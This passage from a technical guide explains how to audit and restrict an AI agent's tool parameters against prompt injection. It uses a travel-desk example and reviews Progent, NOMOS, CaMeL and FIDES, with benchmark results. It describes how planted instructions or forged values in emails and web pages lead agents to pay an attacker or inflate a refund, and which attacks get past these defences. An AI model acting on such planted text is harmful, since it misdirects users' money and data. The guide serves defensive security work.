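A handler can check that a booking belongs to the open customer, but not whether the employee asked for a note. A call-level policy can check the latter because it runs between the orchestrator and the handler and can take the current task into account.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system in which a language model writes such a policy from the user's request. Suppose an employee asks the agent to read a hotel's page about rooms and add a note to booking B-2041. In simplified form, the policy would be:

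```text
allow read_web_page   if url is "https://www.hotel-azul.example/rooms"
allow update_booking  if booking_id is "B-2041"
block everything else
```

Ordinary code compares every call with these rules, so hidden text on the hotel's page can't lead to an export or a note on another booking. Some tasks need permissions that only become apparent along the way, so the model may propose a new policy after each tool result. A logic solver then checks whether the new policy would allow any call the old one blocked. Progent applies narrower policies automatically but requires approval for wider ones. Only 6% of the updates in the tests were wider.

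Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. To imitate a careless user, they automatically approved every wider policy, and the attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and to 0% with hand-written rules.

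Other researchers have since found conditions in which Progent does worse. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, compared it with their own system, which turns an organisation's written policy into fixed rules before the agent runs. They used AgentDojo's banking tasks and a small open model, Gemma 4 26B. In another test, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, averaged results from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5:

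| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo banking | None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo banking | Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo banking | NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Altered decisions | None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Altered decisions | Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |

In the banking test, 12 of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved two requests to pay a bill without naming the account. A policy written from such a request can't specify the recipient, so the attacker's account number passed. NOMOS applied a rule from the bank's policy that permitted payments only to recipients the user had named or already paid. The rule blocked the attacks on both requests, but it also blocked one of the legitimate payments, because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attack trials, the agent diverted money to an existing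 payee, which the rule allowed.

The altered decisions in the last two rows are closer to what a parameter audit deals with. Most earlier benchmarks plant an instruction to do something else, whereas Zhang, Bertran and colleagues planted text that changes a value in a call the task already needs. In one case, the agent has to refund a damaged purchase. The order record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99 as the correct refund. An allowlist of tools has no effect here because the agent is supposed to use the refund tool. With Progent in place, the two models that the researchers examined in detail made 116 such calls, and Progent's rules on arguments blocked eight of them.

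Zhang, Bertran and colleagues suggest accepting each important argument only from a source authorized to set it. For a refund, the simplest way is to have the handler read the amount from the order record, so the model no longer sets that parameter.

Generated rules also need testing. When Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from an airline's policy, 36.7% of the candidate rules were structurally defective. One required the user to log in before any action, which blocked the two tools that perform the login. In another domain, the researchers replayed the rules against records of an unprotected agent's work and found that one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls in runs that had completed their task. A team can run the same test on its own logs before switching a policy on.

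A strict policy may do more harm than good if the model already resists the attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small banking test, with 20 attack trials per condition, in which no attacks succeeded against two 2026 models even without a defence. A strict list of known payees reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee.

### Tracking where a value came from

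Data-flow tracking attaches a label to each value that records its origin, and checks the labels when the agent calls a tool. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give a compact definition. A label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), ordered so that T ⊑ U. Anything made from both kinds of data is untrusted, written T ⊔ U = U. A call may run if

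ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

ℓ is the label of the text that led to the call, and ℓᵢ is the label of argument i. The policy sets the limits π_f for the call and πᵢ for argument i. At the travel desk, the limit for `booking_id` would be T and the limit for `note` would be U. The agent could then copy a meal request from a customer's email into a note but could not take the booking number from the same email.

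This works only if untrusted text doesn't influence the model that plans the calls. CaMeL, a 2025 system, therefore uses two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second, quarantined model extracts details from emails and web pages. CaMeL stores each result as a variable labelled with its sources and permitted readers, and applies the policy when the program passes the variable to a tool. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

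A similar system, FIDES, lets the planning model inspect untrusted text if necessary, but then restricts what it may do next. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports 152 successful attacks against an ordinary GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo and none against FIDES. The loss of completed tasks was considerable:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
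| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The policies in that test did not check whether arguments came from trusted sources. They stopped untrusted text from triggering a sensitive call, but the quarantined model could still extract a false value for a call the user had requested. An auditor of such a system has to find out which arguments have their own limits.

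How well a policy protects against forged data depends on how strict it is. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded in 49.1% of cases without a defence and in 23.1% with CaMeL's normal policies. A strict mode reduced this to zero by also tracking indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value determines which part of the program runs.

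In tests of altered decisions by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, CaMeL let through only 1.3% of attacks, but the agent completed just 13.3% of ordinary tasks. Its failure on the rest probably prevented some attacks too. A filter that removed suspicious text before the model read it did better overall, letting through 6.6% of attacks while the agent completed 98.0% of tasks. But the filter offers no guarantee, and it often missed false statements of fact, which look like ordinary data.

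Newer designs let agents complete some of the tasks that earlier restrictions prevented. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES and told the planning model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a GPT-4o agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy, 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from, and 83.7% with neither policy.

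Most of these results come from older models and fixed sets of attacks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) warns that a low success rate for fixed attacks does not prove a defence is robust, because attackers who know the defence often get past it.

Data-flow tracking would be hard to justify at the travel desk, because much of the agent's work depends on the content of customers' emails and the handlers already check who owns each record. A short hand-written policy is probably enough, such as one allowing a single note for each request an employee makes. Tracking is easier to justify for an agent that can send money or messages to arbitrary people, because a handler often can't determine the right recipient.

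### Accounts and sandboxes

The last restriction limits the damage when the others fail. Each handler should run under an account with only the permissions it needs, inside a container or other sandbox that gives it:

- write access to one folder at most
- no passwords or keys in its environment that it doesn't use
- outgoing connections only to listed systems
- a maximum running time and amount of memory

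A sandbox can't protect anything that the team deliberately makes available inside it. If a container has the whole customer database attached, a hostile query can read all of it. Tools that move data across the boundary need their own checks. For example, the download helper in Semantic Kernel let an agent write files outside its sandbox. The auditor can test the limits by running a small program under the handler's account that tries to open a marker file, contact an unlisted address and read another office's bookings.

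The travel desk's web tool already runs in a container. The agency now gives `search_bookings`, `run_report` and `update_booking` a separate database role for each office. The role for `update_booking` may change only the `note` column, and it needs a row-level policy that covers updates as well as reads. The two file tools still share an account that can access every office's files.

### The travel desk before and after

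With the maximum for `limit`, the new database roles and length limits on `text` and `note`, the agency has restricted all twelve parameters. The number after each grade is the priority total:

| Original parameter | Before | Restriction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run_report.sql` | Program text, 7 | Choice of named reports (`report`) | Fixed choice, 0 |
| `save_export.format` | Expression, 6 | Three formats, enforced in the handler | Fixed choice, 1 |
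| `search_bookings.filter` | Expression, 5 | Listed fields and operators, with bound values | Plain value, 1 |
| `save_export.path` | Locator, 5 | The server chooses the path | Removed |
| `update_booking.customer_id` | Locator, 5 | The server supplies the open record's customer | Removed |
| `update_booking.booking_id` | Locator, 5 | Must belong to that customer | Checked locator, 2 |
| `read_attachment.path` | Locator, 4 | Number of an attachment that belongs to that customer (`attachment_id`) | Checked locator, 3 |
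| `read_web_page.url` | Locator, 4 | Listed hosts, no query string, container | Checked locator, 3 |
| `read_web_page.selector` | Expression, 4 | Choice of page regions (`region`) | Fixed choice, 0 |
| `search_bookings.limit` | Plain value, 3 | From 1 to 100 | Plain value, 1 |
| `search_bookings.text` | Plain value, 2 | Maximum length, office role | Plain value, 1 |
| `update_booking.note` | Plain value, 2 | Maximum length, office role | Plain value, 1 |

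The model can now set ten parameters, none of which accepts an expression or program text. The locators will need the most attention, because a later change could break the checks that keep them safe. Despite its low total, `note` can still carry a planted instruction into another conversation.

### Accepting a repair and recording it

OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, covers tools in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Under "excessive agency", it advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, give each tool the fewest permissions it needs, run it with the user's own rights, and have the systems behind it authorise every request. A team can turn that advice into conditions that every parameter must meet before release:

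- The agent's job requires the parameter, and the server doesn't already have the value.
- The handler rejects each hostile class in the test plan when the auditor calls it directly.
- The systems behind the handler check the user's rights to the particular record or file.
- The handler's account can reach no more than the user can, or a named person has accepted the difference.
- Ordinary requests still work.

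A finding should contain enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test after the original auditor has left. For the flaw in `format`, the record could be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parameter and version | `save_export.format`, with the versions of the handler and converter |
| Possible origin | Employee's request, or text from a customer that the model has read |
| Sink | The converter's option parser, with the file and line number |
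| Test | A value from the class "command options", sent directly to the handler |
| Observed effect | The converter started and accepted the value as an option |
| Delivery through the agent | Number of trials, model version, and how often the value arrived |
| Repair | Allowlist of three formats in the handler |
| Retest | The same value fails, and all three formats still work |
| Remaining risk | The handler's account can reach other offices' files |

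The exact test value belongs in a restricted file, because the record may circulate widely before the repair is in use.

### When to audit again

The direct tests are fast enough to run whenever a developer changes the code. The team should also capture the list of tools automatically and compare it with the approved inventory, which would reveal a new tool from a plugin on the day it appeared. Other changes call for a particular part of the audit:

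| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new or altered tool, parameter or schema | Inventory, trace, grading and tests for that tool |
| An upgrade of a framework, MCP server, database library or converter | Tool list, traces into the changed software, direct tests |
| A new model or new instructions for the model | Agent-driven tests |
| A new source of text, such as a chat channel | Possible origins in the inventory, agent-driven tests |
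| New permissions for an account or container | Privilege points and sandbox tests |
| A tool that changes the session, such as one that opens customer records | Every check that relies on the session |

The last change is easy to miss because it leaves the existing handlers untouched, and `update_booking` would still pass all its old tests.

### What to log at the handler

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software for running agents that separates the call a model proposes from the host application's decision to allow it, and records both. After a failure, the host can then work out which call or decision caused it. They don't measure how well this works, but the separation is useful in any log. An entry for the travel desk could look like this:

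```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:42:07Z",
  "conversation": "c-7719",
  "employee": "e-31",
  "open_customer": "A",
  "tool": "update_booking",
  "handler_version": "4.2",
  "model_arguments": {"booking_id": "B-2077", "note_length": 64},
  "read_before_call": ["email 5512", "www.hotel-azul.example"],
  "decision": "rejected: no such booking for this customer",
  "rows_changed": 0
}
```

The handler records the arguments exactly as it received them, except for private text, along with the values the server supplied. The orchestrator adds a list of what the model had read. In this entry, the model tried to change a booking that doesn't belong to the open customer, shortly after reading an email and a hotel's page. The email and the page are the first places to look for planted instructions.

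Rejected calls make good alerts because the travel desk's ordinary work should produce few of them. A single rejection may be a model's mistake, but a person should review several that follow the same email. The handler should write each log entry in a structured format that escapes line breaks, so that a hostile value can't add false entries. Logs hold personal data, so the agency should restrict who can read them and store long texts such as notes separately.

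### Searching the time before a patch

A team can't tell from installing a patch whether someone had already exploited the flaw. For the two Semantic Kernel flaws, Microsoft recommends first identifying when each installation was vulnerable, from the day the team deployed the vulnerable version to the day it installed the fixed one. It then recommends searching that period for signs of an attack on the host, such as unexpected programs started by the agent's process, outgoing connections, and files that would let an attacker return.

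Microsoft supplies two ready-made searches for its Defender security software that look for command shells and similar programs started by a Semantic Kernel process. A team has to adapt them before relying on a clean result. Both cover only the last 30 days, but an agent may have been vulnerable for much longer. They identify an agent mainly by its framework's name in a command line or folder, so they can miss one installed under another name. Because they look for new processes started by the agent, they would also miss an attack through the download flaw, which wrote a file that Windows itself ran at the next sign-in. Finding that attack requires a search for files created in the Startup folder.

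If the search finds suspicious activity, Microsoft advises treating the host as possibly compromised. The team should replace every password and token that the agent could reach, and investigate which data and systems were accessible from that machine.

For the travel desk's `format` flaw, the window begins when the agency first deployed the old handler. The auditor searches the handler's log for any format other than CSV or PDF, the only two the tool offered before the repair added a spreadsheet format. If the handler kept no log, the operating system's record of the converter's command lines may contain the same values. The auditor also looks for files the converter wrote outside the exports folder. If none of these records goes back far enough, the finding should state which dates the agency can't account for. Shi, Fu and colleagues found that unpatched flaws in MCP servers had been public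 for an average of 92 days when their study ended, so a log that covers only a month would often be too short.
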